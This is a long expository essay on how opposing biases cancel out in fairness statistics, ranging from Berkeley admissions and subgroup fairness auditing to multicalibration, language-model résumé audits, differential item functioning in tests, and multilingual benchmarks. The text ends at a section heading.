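Comparing admission rates within departments assumes that the choice of department raises no fairness concern, which critics of the verdict that Berkeley was fair dispute. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that the outcome can still be judged unfair because of what led women to choose their departments, such as socialisation. Bickel and colleagues largely agreed. They cleared the admissions committees "on the whole" but wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. They pointed to mathematics in particular. Schools had not prepared girls and boys equally for the subject, and departments that required less of it tended to be harder to enter, partly because their students took longer to finish and so freed fewer places each year.

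A stronger version of the objection puts some of the blame on the university. Berkeley's 1970 *Report of the Subcommittee on the Status of Academic Women* concluded that the university was discriminating against women, "consciously or not", and cited how few of them held academic posts. That report concerned appointments, not student admissions. But if a department with hardly any women on its staff discouraged women from applying, the effect would appear in who applied, not in whom it admitted. Splitting the data by department would then remove part of the discrimination from the measurement. Similarly, if a university gives the fields that women prefer fewer places per applicant, women will get in less often than men overall, even when every committee is fair and no department's figures show a gap.

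## Classifiers that look fair by race and by gender separately

Splitting Berkeley's applicants by department as well as by sex changed the result. People also belong to several social groups at once, yet many fairness tests compare one pair of groups at a time, first men with women and then, say, Black people with white people. A classifier (software that sorts cases into categories such as "accept" and "reject") can pass both comparisons and still treat people very differently depending on their combination of race and gender.

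*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes the extreme case, in which a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier accepts only the Black men and white women.

| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

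The gap between men and women is +100 points among Black people and −100 points among white people, so it averages zero. The racial gap is +100 points among men and −100 points among women, so it also averages zero. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, whether it is deliberate or accidental.

Milder versions pass the same two tests. Suppose each race and each gender has an acceptance rate of 50%. If the rate for Black men is 50 + *d* percent, the rates for Black women and white men must both be 50 − *d* percent to keep the Black and male averages at 50%, and the rate for white women must be 50 + *d* percent. Any *d* from −50 to 50 gives the same rates by race and by gender. The large American employers showed a weak version of this pattern, since a female name helped white applicants and hurt Black ones.

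Checking every pair of attributes can still miss a bias that appears only when three are combined. For example, if three yes-or-no attributes are evenly and independently distributed, and a classifier accepts only people who have an even number of them, the acceptance rate is exactly 50% in every group defined by one or two attributes. But among the eight groups defined by all three, the rate is 100% in four and 0% in the other four.

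### Averaging two kinds of error

Opposite gaps can also cancel between types of error, even when there are only two groups. A classifier's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people it accepts, and its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people it accepts. A common fairness standard, equality of odds, requires both rates to be the same in both groups. To summarise the two gaps in one number, the open-source library AI Fairness 360, or AIF360, offers the average odds difference:

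$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\text{FPR}_1 - \text{FPR}_2) + (\text{TPR}_1 - \text{TPR}_2)\big],$$

where group 1 is the unprivileged group and group 2 the privileged one. The library also offers a version that takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging. Its documentation has the same note for both: "A value of 0 indicates equality of odds." That is true of the absolute version. The signed version is also zero when the gaps are +0.10 and −0.10, and AIF360 repeats the note in the documentation of its newer interface.

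Gaps of +0.10 and −0.10 mean that the classifier accepts more of the unqualified people and fewer of the qualified people in group 1 than in group 2, so it is worse at telling them apart in group 1. The signed average cannot detect this kind of unfairness, however large. For example, a classifier that is always right about group 2 and decides by coin toss for everyone in group 1 has a signed average of zero.

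Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the documentation of another metrics library, defines "Average Odds" with the sign of the TPR gap reversed. That version does detect the coin toss, but it misses TPR and FPR gaps that are equal in size and in the same direction.

| Classifier | FPR gap | TPR gap | AIF360, signed | Fidelity | AIF360, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly less accurate for group 1 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
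| Coin toss for group 1, perfect for group 2 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepts all of group 1, none of group 2 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two auditors using metrics with nearly the same name could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the last two classifiers. IBM's *Average odds difference metric* (2025) offers the measure for generative AI prompts that classify text and describes it as a difference in false positive and false *negative* rates. The false negative rate is one minus the TPR, so a signed average of those two gaps would cancel in the same cases as Fidelity's. Reporting the two gaps separately avoids the problem.

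### Reporting every cell

The simplest remedy is to publish the results for each combination of attributes. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial gender classifiers on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
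|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

These errors did not cancel out. All three systems were less accurate on women than on men and on darker skin than on lighter skin, so separate comparisons by gender and skin type would have revealed disparities. But they would have understated the problem and been misleading about who was affected. Face++ was as accurate on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so its entire gap by skin type came from women.

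The usual test sets also gave little weight to darker-skinned women, the group with the highest error rate. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6% of the people in one standard collection of faces and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. On a test set with 80% lighter-skinned faces and as many women as men, the error rates above would give Face++ an overall error rate of about 6%, even though it misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women.

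### Searching for the worst-treated group

An auditor can check all four cells when there are two binary attributes, but needs a way to search when there are many. Kearns and colleagues give each group a score of αβ, where α is the group's share of the population and β is the absolute difference between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. A classifier passes at tolerance γ if αβ ≤ γ for every group under consideration. In the opening example, Black men are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points above the overall rate, so their score is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, while Black people as a whole score zero because their acceptance rate equals the overall rate.

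The search has to exclude some groups. Any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it misclassified, but nobody could have named that set beforehand. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can identify using protected attributes such as race and gender.

Their main result connects this search to machine learning. If a group's acceptance rate differs from everyone else's, then knowing who belongs to the group helps to predict the classifier's decisions. When the classifier accepts half the population, a little algebra makes the link exact. Someone who guesses one decision for all members of the group and the other decision for everybody else will be right with probability

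$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\alpha\beta.$$

In the example, guessing "accept" for Black men and "reject" for everyone else correctly predicts the classifier's decision 75% of the time, while guessing from race alone or gender alone is right half the time. So an auditor can look for mistreated groups by training a second model to predict the classifier's decisions from protected attributes only.

Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can always find a group that a classifier treats unfairly, even when groups are defined by simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data, though. Finding such a group is therefore stronger evidence than finding none, because the method may have been too weak to detect one.

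The same idea can be used to train a fairer classifier. One program, the Learner, reduces its errors while a second, the Auditor, searches for the group with the largest unfairness score. The Learner is then penalized for that group. Kearns and colleagues tried this on 1,994 US communities, predicting which 30% had the most violent crime. The Auditor used 18 attributes, most of them about race, to search for groups of communities with unusual false-positive rates. The resulting classifiers ranged from 12% error with an unfairness score of 0.025 to about 21% error with a score of zero. (Always predicting low crime gives 30% error.) A score of 0.025 could mean a 25-point gap in the false-positive rate for a group whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of all communities. All these figures come from the training data, so the results might be worse on new communities.

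In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), the same researchers used four datasets to train classifiers to be fair only on each attribute separately. These classifiers were still substantially unfair to subgroups, so gerrymandering can arise without anyone intending it. Large improvements in subgroup fairness reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Multicalibration

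Many systems output a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will repay, and leave the decision to somebody else. These predictions are calibrated for a group if, among members given a 70% chance, about 70% repay, and likewise for every other predicted value. But errors can cancel out within a calibrated group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a group in which the event is certain for half the members and impossible for the other half. A predictor that gives everyone 50% is perfectly calibrated for the group, although every prediction is off by 50 percentage points, too low for one half and too high for the other.

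They propose multicalibration, which requires calibration for every group in a large collection at once. For each group *S* and each predicted value *v*,

$$\Big|\, v - \text{average true probability among members of } S \text{ with prediction } v \,\Big| \le \alpha,$$

where α is now the permitted error, and the rule may ignore up to a fraction α of each group. The groups can overlap, and they need not involve race, gender or any other sensitive attribute. If the data contain a simple rule that separates the two halves in the example, and the collection includes the groups it defines, the predictor can no longer give everyone 50%.

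The learning method is easiest to follow in a simpler form, which only makes the average prediction right in every group:

1. Predict 50% for everyone.
2. Find a group whose average prediction differs from its average outcome by more than α.
3. Shift the predictions for all its members by that difference, and go back to step 2 until no such group remains.

Correcting one group can increase the mean error in another, but the shifts eventually stop. Mean squared error equals squared mean error plus variance, as in the first section, and each shift removes the squared mean error for the group. If every group contains at least a share γ of the population, each shift lowers the overall mean squared error by at least α²γ. That error starts at 0.25 or less, so, ignoring sampling error, there can be at most 1/(4α²γ) shifts, or 250 if α and γ are both 0.1. For full multicalibration, the method corrects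 people who share both a group and a predicted value, which takes more steps because those sets are smaller.

Multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an existing predictor can be adjusted to satisfy it while raising its mean squared error by less than 6α. The amount of data they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows fast as the tolerance α shrinks, and halving α multiplies their bound by about 45. Computing time is harder to limit, for the same reason that auditing is hard.

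Multicalibration can conflict with equal acceptance rates. Suppose Black men and white women always repaid their loans and nobody else did. A perfectly multicalibrated predictor would give those two groups a 100% chance of repayment and everyone else 0%, and a lender who followed it would reproduce the opening table. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend accuracy with the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. They argue that a genetic-testing company should predict the risk accurately both inside and outside that population, and should not lower its estimates for Ashkenazi customers to equalize error rates. They concede that data can be unfair, for instance if past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries, and that multicalibration does not correct this. The choice between the two remedies therefore depends on whether the recorded outcomes are a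 fair basis for the decision.

### Language models

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a GPT model scored résumés with randomly assigned names that suggested the applicant's race and gender. As a group, applicants who were female or Black scored higher on average than white men. When the scores were converted into chances of being hired, Black women were 1.7 percentage points ahead of white men and white women were 1.4 points ahead, but Black men were 1.4 points behind. If the three groups are the same size, they average 0.6 points ahead of white men, which hides the penalty for Black men.

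The résumé-screening audit by Gao and colleagues measured race and gender gaps separately, and GPT-5.4-mini's average gap was close to zero on both. An even-handed model would produce that result, but so could a model that favoured Black men and white women. Comparing the results for Black men, Black women, white men and white women would distinguish the two.

Examining race and gender together does not always reveal a bias that examining them separately would miss. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When the advertisements used "coded-exclusion" language, the average rating was 6.80 for Black women and 6.78 for Black men, the lowest of any race. The researchers found no evidence that the effect of race depended on gender (P = 0.21 for these advertisements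 and 0.62 for inclusive ones).

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether results for one attribute hold when another is added. The researchers added a word such as "White" or "female" to existing test items and compared each model's answers before and after. In one task, models judged whether a text was biased. Adding "White" to items about gender changed LLaMA-3.3-70B's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by only 0.002, but 21% of its correct answers became wrong and 22% of its wrong answers became right.

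Some of that churn may be a reaction to any change in wording. Zhang and colleagues checked this on a different task with five other models by adding the word "standing". On average, F1 fell by 0.008 with "standing" and rose by 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black". So the racial words had their own effects on that task, but the check does not show how many of LLaMA's reversals were due to race. The F1 changes are also flawed. For Qwen3-8B, adding "female" to items about race reversed no answers, yet F1 rose by 0.023. That can happen only if the two scores cover different mixes of items, which is the same composition effect as in the Berkeley case.

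### Small cells and chosen categories

Ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 1,024 cells. A dataset of 10,000 people averages about ten people per cell. At that size, an acceptance rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 points, so some cells will look badly treated by chance alone.

Chance differences between groups most distort statistics that compare the best-treated group with the worst. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. Suppose a system gives everyone the same 65% chance of a good score, and an auditor has 100 people per group. With two groups, the lower rate will average about 92% of the higher one, but with ten groups, the lowest will average only about 80% of the highest, so the system would fail the four-fifths test about half the time.

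That complicates the results in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), which compares language models with its authors' own hiring software. GPT-4o scored men at 99.7% of the rate for women, but the combination of race and gender with the lowest rate reached only 77% of the rate for Asian men, who had the highest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, the figure was 62%, with a margin of 8 points. Gaps that large are probably not all noise. The paper argues that noise cannot explain them because rates vary so much between groups, but noise also makes rates vary. A noise-corrected variance, like the one for the 108 employers, would be better evidence. An auditor who tests many subgroups must also correct for the number of tests.

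Weighting cells by size, as Kearns and colleagues do, keeps tiny groups from dominating the result, but it can also make a large disparity look very small. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, applied such a measure to six models answering questions about people of different races and genders, and every score was 0.02 or lower. Their data use up to 15 racial labels. If there were thirty equal cells, each would hold about 3% of the items, so even the worst possible treatment of one cell could not raise the score above about 0.03. A second measure, which compares the rates of the best- and worst-treated cells without weighting, gave Llama-3 a ratio of about 11 to 1 on questions where its weighted score was 0.02. For the other five models the ratio was infinite, because at least one cell had no favourable answers. When cells are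 sparse, almost any model will get a low weighted score and a high unweighted ratio.

Boufaied and colleagues also report that models answered more accurately when the right answer fitted a stereotype about race and class, but that five of the six answered less accurately when it fitted a stereotype about race and gender. Averaging the two results would partly hide both effects. The race and gender result needs checking, however, because the published accuracy on answers that contradict a stereotype is identical to the published bias score for all six models, which suggests a copying error.

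Someone also has to choose the cells. The 15 racial labels list "African", "African American" and "Black" separately. Merging them would give larger and less noisy cells but could let opposite biases cancel inside the merged group. The same could happen in the example AIF360's documentation uses to illustrate its metrics, where one combination of sex and age is the privileged group and all other combinations form the unprivileged group. Kearns and colleagues left gender out of their search of the crime data, though they note that it arguably should have been included.

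An audit's result also depends on what it compares. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), models rated résumés with male names, female names or no name. One Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant lower with either a male or a female name than with no name, and one Claude model rated a well-qualified applicant higher with either. An audit that compared only male names with female names could miss both effects, because it would measure only the difference between the two shifts.

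## Test questions that favour different groups

In the résumé experiments, researchers could give two applicants the same qualifications and change only the name, but they can't do that with pupils sitting an exam. If boys answer a question correctly more often than girls, the question may favour boys, or the boys may know the subject better. Psychometricians, who study testing, therefore compare boys and girls of equal ability. If a question (an "item") is still easier for one group, it has differential item functioning, or DIF.

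Many psychometricians accept questions biased in opposite directions if the biases cancel in the total score, because schools and employers usually act on the total. Whether they are right depends partly on how people later use the test, and partly on how anyone can tell that two pupils have equal ability when the main evidence is the test itself.

### The item response curve

An item response curve gives the probability of a correct answer at each level of ability. A common version is

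$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is ability, usually in standard deviations from the average. The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a person has an even chance of answering correctly, and the discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the curve rises. An item without DIF has the same curve for both groups, even if one group has more able members.

If only the difficulty differs between groups, one group has a better chance of answering correctly at every ability, and the DIF is uniform. For example, if the discrimination $a$ is 1 for both groups and the difficulty is 0 for group X and 0.5 for group Y, people of average ability have a 50% chance in X and a 38% chance in Y. If the discrimination differs, the curves cross, and the favoured group changes with ability. The item in the next table has a difficulty of 0 for both groups but a discrimination of 1 for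 X and 2 for Y.

| Ability | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X correct | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Group Y correct | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Gap in points (Y minus X) | −10 | −15 | 0 | +15 | +10 |

In 1988, the psychometrician Nambury Raju proposed measuring DIF by the area between the two curves. The signed area subtracts the parts where Y is ahead from the parts where X is ahead, and the unsigned area adds them:

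$$\text{signed} = \int (P_X - P_Y)\,d\theta = b_Y - b_X, \qquad \text{unsigned} = \int |P_X - P_Y|\,d\theta.$$

For the uniform item, both areas are 0.5. For the crossing item, the signed area is zero because the two difficulties are equal. When they are, the unsigned area works out as

$$2 \ln 2 \left|\frac{1}{a_X} - \frac{1}{a_Y}\right| = 2 \times 0.693 \times 0.5 \approx 0.69.$$

Li and Zumbo (2009), in *Impact of Differential Item Functioning on Subsequent Statistical Conclusions*, treat an area of 0.4 as small, 0.6 as moderate and 0.8 as large. So an item with a signed area of zero can have more than moderate DIF.

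As Oshima and Morris point out in *An NCME Instructional Module on Raju's Differential Functioning of Items and Tests*, Raju's areas give equal weight to every ability, however few people have it. The signed area can therefore be zero even when gains and losses don't balance among the people who take the test. If half of them have an ability of 0 and half an ability of +1, the crossing item favours Y by 7.5 points on average.

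### From items to the whole test

Van der Linden, Raju and Fleer (1995), in *IRT-based internal measures of differential functioning of items and tests*, proposed indices that connect the items to the total score and give more weight to common abilities. Let $d_i(\theta)$ be the gap between the groups on item $i$ at ability $\theta$. Adding these gaps over all items gives $D(\theta)$, the gap in expected total score. With $E$ for the average over the abilities found in one of the groups, usually the minority, the indices are:

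- $E[d_i^2]$ for an item's noncompensatory DIF, which cannot cancel
- $E[D^2]$ for the whole test
- $E[d_i D]$ for an item's compensatory DIF, which is its contribution to the index for the whole test.

Because $D$ is the sum of the $d_i$, $D^2$ is the sum of the products $d_i D$. The compensatory indices therefore add up exactly to the index for the whole test. Suppose a three-item test has the same gaps at every ability:

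| | Gap | Noncompensatory index | Compensatory index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | +0.10 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| Item 2 | +0.10 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| Item 3 | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Whole test | +0.10 | | 0.01 |

The noncompensatory index is the same for all three items, but dropping item 1 has a very different effect from dropping item 3. Without item 1, the biases in the other two cancel out and the test's index falls to zero. Without item 3, the gap in total scores doubles to 0.20 and the index quadruples to 0.04. Removing an item because it has DIF can therefore make the total score less fair. Oshima and Morris suggest using the compensatory index to build a test whose total score has as little bias as possible, since it is often impractical to write items with no gender or ethnic differences.

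Researchers have struggled to tell when these indices are larger than chance would produce. The original significance tests flagged too many fair items in large samples. Raju then recommended a fixed threshold of 0.006 for the noncompensatory index, equivalent to a typical gap of about 8 points. Later simulations showed that the right threshold depends on the sample size and the model. *A Differential Response Functioning Framework for Understanding Item, Bundle, and Test Bias* (Chalmers, 2016) adds that nobody had published the false-alarm rate of the whole-test index.

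Chalmers, Counsell and Flora offered two replacements in 2016, both measured in points on the test:

$$\text{signed} = \int [T_X(\theta) - T_Y(\theta)]\,g(\theta)\,d\theta, \qquad \text{unsigned} = \int |T_X(\theta) - T_Y(\theta)|\,g(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $T$ is a group's expected total score and $g$ is the weight given to each ability. On the 140-point test in *Measuring visual ability in linguistically diverse populations*, for example, the signed statistic can run from −140 to 140 and the unsigned one from 0 to 140. To allow for sampling error, the method draws many sets of item parameters that are plausible given the data and recalculates the statistic for each set. According to Chalmers, the signed statistic's false-alarm rate in simulations was at or slightly below the intended level.

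The unsigned statistic takes the absolute value only after adding up the items, so it prevents cancellation between abilities but not between items. *Measurement equivalence of the Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire (4DSQ)*, a study of a mental-health questionnaire, also reports a measure that takes the absolute value for each item before adding them up. The next table compares all three measures on two-item tests, with half of the test takers at ability −1 and half at +1.

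| Two-item test | Signed gap in total | Unsigned gap in total | Sum of unsigned item gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item favours X by 10 points, the other favours Y by 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Both items cross, as in the earlier table | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both items favour Y by 10 points | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The questionnaire study treats the middle measure as the true effect of DIF on people's scores, which is reasonable for anyone who will only use the total. But in the first row, only the last column shows that the items are biased.

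### Simulated tests with opposite biases

Li and Zumbo simulated a 38-question test using question properties from TOEFL, an exam in English as a foreign language. They gave two groups the same distribution of ability, so any statistically significant difference between the groups' average totals was a false alarm. When no question favoured either group, a standard significance test at the 5% level gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as it should. When 16 questions all favoured the same group, the rate was too high for every sample size and every size of advantage they tried.

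They then split the 16 items so that some favoured each group. When eight favoured each, the false-alarm rate returned to normal, even with a large amount of DIF in each item, and the groups' average totals were almost equal. Some uneven splits also kept the rate acceptable, such as five items favouring one group and 11 the other, with a small amount of DIF per item and 50 people per group. The totals were still biased in that case, but the samples were too small to reveal the bias. False alarms became more common in larger samples, and the spurious difference between the groups grew as the split became more uneven.

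Cancellation can protect individual scores as well as group averages. Tennant and Pallant (2007), in *DIF matters*, simulated questionnaires answered by 200 men and 200 women and estimated each person's standing with and without the effect of the biased items. They counted how many estimates differed by more than half a logit. (A logit is a unit of log-odds, and half a logit raises a 50% chance to 62%.)

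| Items in the questionnaire | Items with DIF | Estimates differing by more than half a logit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 favour men | 0.75% |
| 10 | 2 favour men | 4% |
| 5 | 2 favour men | 39.4% |
| 10 | 1 favours men, 1 favours women | 0% |

In the last questionnaire, where the two items had equal and opposite DIF, no estimate changed by more than 0.06 logits.

Both simulations had cancellation built in. The developer of a real test has to find out whether it is there.

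### Artificial DIF

Analysts cannot observe ability directly, so they often match people on their total scores. Among people who scored 12, the item scores must add up to 12 for both men and women, so the gaps between men and women must add up to zero across the items. If some items favour men, others will appear to favour women, even if those items are fair. Psychometricians call this artificial differential item functioning (DIF).

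Suppose a test has five items that depend equally on ability, and on two of them men are 20 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than equally able women. Men then score 0.4 points more in total, on average, than women of the same ability. If a man and a woman have the same expected total, the man must be less able, by enough to offset those 0.4 points. This lowers his chance of answering each of the five items correctly by 8 percentage points.

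| | Two biased items | Three fair items |
|---|---|---|
| True gap at equal ability (men minus women) | +20 | 0 |
| Gap at equal total score | +12 | −8 |

Both biased items favour men, and nothing offsets them. An analyst who trusted the second row would wrongly conclude that the item biases cancel, since two gaps of +12 and three of −8 add up to zero. With 20 items instead of five, the apparent gaps would be +18 and −2, and the artificial DIF might be too small to notice.

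In Tennant and Pallant's five-item questionnaire, one fair item showed statistically significant DIF in women's favour, but this DIF disappeared when they removed the two biased items. They warn that an analyst might see such a pattern and conclude that the biases cancel out, but the biased items had widened the estimated difference between men and women from 0.18 to 0.33 logits.

### Anchor items

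The usual remedy is to match people on anchor items, which the analyst assumes to be free of DIF. But to choose these items, the analyst must already know which ones have DIF, which is what the analysis is meant to find out. Oshima and Morris recommend matching the groups twice, first on every item and then on only the items that did not show large DIF. This can work when few items are biased. But *Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (Halpin, 2024) cites simulations in which methods of choosing anchors failed badly once a quarter or more of the items were biased in the same direction.

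Even unlimited data would not show which items are the right anchors. Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, use a made-up example of a three-item arithmetic test taken by pupils in the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school. They use the Rasch model, in which every item has the same discrimination. The model's probabilities depend only on ability minus difficulty, $\theta - b$, so adding the same constant to everyone's ability and every item's difficulty leaves them unchanged. An analyst can add a different constant for each group, so the data show only how difficult each group found the items relative to one another.

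In this example, item 1 is 1.5 logits harder relative to the other two for the secondary pupils than for the primary pupils. The analyst can describe that in several ways:

| Assumption used to match the groups | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 2 and 3 have no DIF | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 1 has no DIF | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| DIF averages zero | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

(The figures show how much harder, in logits, each item is for secondary pupils of equal ability.) All three rows fit the data equally well. In the third, the biases cancel exactly only because the analyst assumed they do. The choice of assumption also affects how many pupils pass. Bechger and colleagues show a pass mark that half of the secondary pupils would reach under the first assumption but only about 10% under the second.

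An aggregate score reflects the average bias across items but does not show how much the bias varies between them. A DIF analysis can measure that variation, but it cannot separate the average bias from a real difference in ability. Showing that opposite item biases cancel therefore requires something besides the pupils' answers, such as knowledge of what they have studied or an assumption about how many items are fair.

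Halpin's method assumes that enough items are free of DIF. Each item gives its own estimate of the difference in ability between the groups, and items without DIF all give the same estimate, apart from sampling error. Halpin compares the plain average of these estimates with a robust average that gives little or no weight to outliers. If the plain average is 0.5 standard deviations and the robust average is 0.4, DIF has inflated the measured difference by 0.1. With enough data, the robust average is correct whenever fewer than half of the items have DIF. If no two items with DIF are biased by the same amount, two items without DIF are enough.

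If the plain and weighted averages are equal, it can mean that no item has DIF, that the biases cancel, or that both averages are wrong by the same amount. Halpin gives the example of three items that estimate the difference between the groups as 1, 4 and 10. The plain average is 5, and so is a weighted average that ignores the first item and gives the others weights of 5/6 and 1/6. If at least one item is fair, the true difference must be 1, 4 or 10, so both averages are wrong.

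It is not always safe to assume that most items are fair. Bechger and colleagues examined a 15-item section of an intelligence test that some 12-year-olds had taken on a computer and others on paper. The items looked the same in both versions, but their relative difficulties differed between the versions (p below 0.0001). The items appeared to form three clusters, of seven, five and three items, with stable relative difficulties within each cluster. No cluster contained most of the items, so counting items could not convincingly show which cluster was fair.

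### Is a balanced test fair?

The case for accepting balanced DIF is that people use tests to compare totals. If the biases cancel at every ability level, two equally able people can expect the same total whichever group they belong to. Chalmers argues that small or balanced item effects may matter little to a test developer. Tennant and Pallant cite Denny Borsboom's argument that total scores can be suitable for comparing populations even when individual items have DIF. They also note that removing the worst item can increase the bias in the total, as it did in the three-item example. Li and Zumbo's simulations support accepting balanced DIF as long as the balance is close to exact.

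However, this balance depends on which items the test includes and how they are weighted. If four items have gaps of +10, +10, −10 and −10 points, dropping any one of them leaves a gap of 10 points in the total, and doubling the weight of the first two leaves a gap of 20. If the positive items are about algebra and the negative ones about geometry, separate scores for the two subjects would be biased in opposite directions. In a computerized test that picks each person's next item based on earlier answers, two people may see different items, so a balance across the whole item pool does not ensure that either person's score is unbiased. Panels of AI judges that rely on opposite biases cancelling likewise depend on fixed membership and fixed weights.

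The balance can also fail when the test stays the same. Suppose an easy item has a difficulty of −1.5 for group X and −0.5 for group Y, and a hard item has a difficulty of 1.5 for X and 0.5 for Y. Both items have a discrimination of 1 for both groups. The signed areas are +1 and −1, so they cancel. But the gap between the groups on each item is largest among people who find it neither too easy nor too hard, so the two items together favour X among lower-ability people and Y among higher-ability people.

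| Gap in points (X minus Y) | Ability −1 | Ability 0 | Ability +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy item | +24.5 | +19.5 | +10.7 |
| Hard item | −10.7 | −19.5 | −24.5 |
| Sum | +13.8 | 0 | −13.8 |

The total score is fair only to people of average ability. A scholarship with a high cutoff would disadvantage X, even though the signed statistic for the whole test would be zero if abilities were spread evenly around the average. Oshima and Morris therefore advise checking for DIF near any cutoff score. Chalmers expects bias in total scores to be concentrated at particular ability levels, and recommends plotting it against ability instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no verdict.

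So the defenders are right about a fixed exam that everyone takes in full, if the biases cancel at the ability levels where decisions are made and there is good reason to trust the anchors. Replacing its items could do more harm than good. But the finding applies only to that exam, scored that way and taken by those groups, so a developer who intends to reuse the items needs to know the DIF of each one.

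### Benchmarks in several languages

AI researchers have begun to apply these methods to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare language models. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 small and medium-sized models on two translated benchmarks. The first, MGSM, has 250 school mathematics problems, which they used in 11 languages. The version of Global MMLU they used has 400 questions on subjects from medicine to business in each of seven languages.

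A "group" in this study is a language version of the benchmark, and the same models take every version. Dhar and colleagues asked whether each question became harder or easier in translation after allowing for the overall difference between the two languages. Their anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages.

| Compared with English | MGSM | Global MMLU |
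|---|---|---|
| Tested questions with significant DIF | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of the shift in difficulty | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

Across both benchmarks, the average shift changes the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model that would otherwise have a 50% chance. For questions with significant DIF, the change is about 38 points. Swahili had the highest rate of significant DIF on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. The rates exclude anchor questions. On MGSM, 63 of the 250 questions were anchors, so about 36% of all questions had significant DIF if none of the anchors did. The rates may also be somewhat too high because models built from the same base model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred independent test takers.

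The method can detect shifts in both directions, but Dhar and colleagues report only their absolute size, so it is unknown whether the shifts cancel. If as many questions became easier as became harder, a model's average score could stay about the same while its results on individual questions changed a lot. If nearly all became harder, the average would fall. Reporting the average signed shift alongside the absolute one would distinguish these cases.

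Even the signed average would be relative to the anchors. If translation into Swahili made every question, including the anchors, harder by the same amount, the analysis would treat the models as less able in Swahili. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that matching on ability is ill-defined here because language itself affects how well models perform. They conclude that the instability comes from specific questions and is not an inherent property of a language. Their results show that some questions shift more than others, but the analysis cannot rule out a shift common to all questions because it removes any such shift before testing them. Anyone who translates a stereotype benchmark has the same difficulty separating a change in the model from a change in the test.

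DIF can distort comparisons between languages even when it barely affects the ranking of models. Dhar and colleagues chose half of each benchmark's questions using their difficulty in one language. The models' ranking on that half closely matched their ranking on the full benchmark in another language, with typical correlations of 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for Global MMLU. A question that becomes harder in Swahili becomes harder for every model, so it need not change which model comes first. But it does change the gap between a model's English and Swahili scores, which people use to judge whether the model serves Swahili speakers as well as English speakers.

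## Stereotype benchmarks for translated and compressed language models

Many tests of social stereotypes have no right answer. They record which of two statements a language model prefers, and testers call the model neutral if its preferences for stereotypes and for their opposites balance out. Researchers also use three popular stereotype tests, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, to find out whether a model's bias changes when people address it in another language or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. After either change, the average score can stay the same or move closer to neutral even though many of the model's individual answers have changed.

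### Why balance counts as neutral

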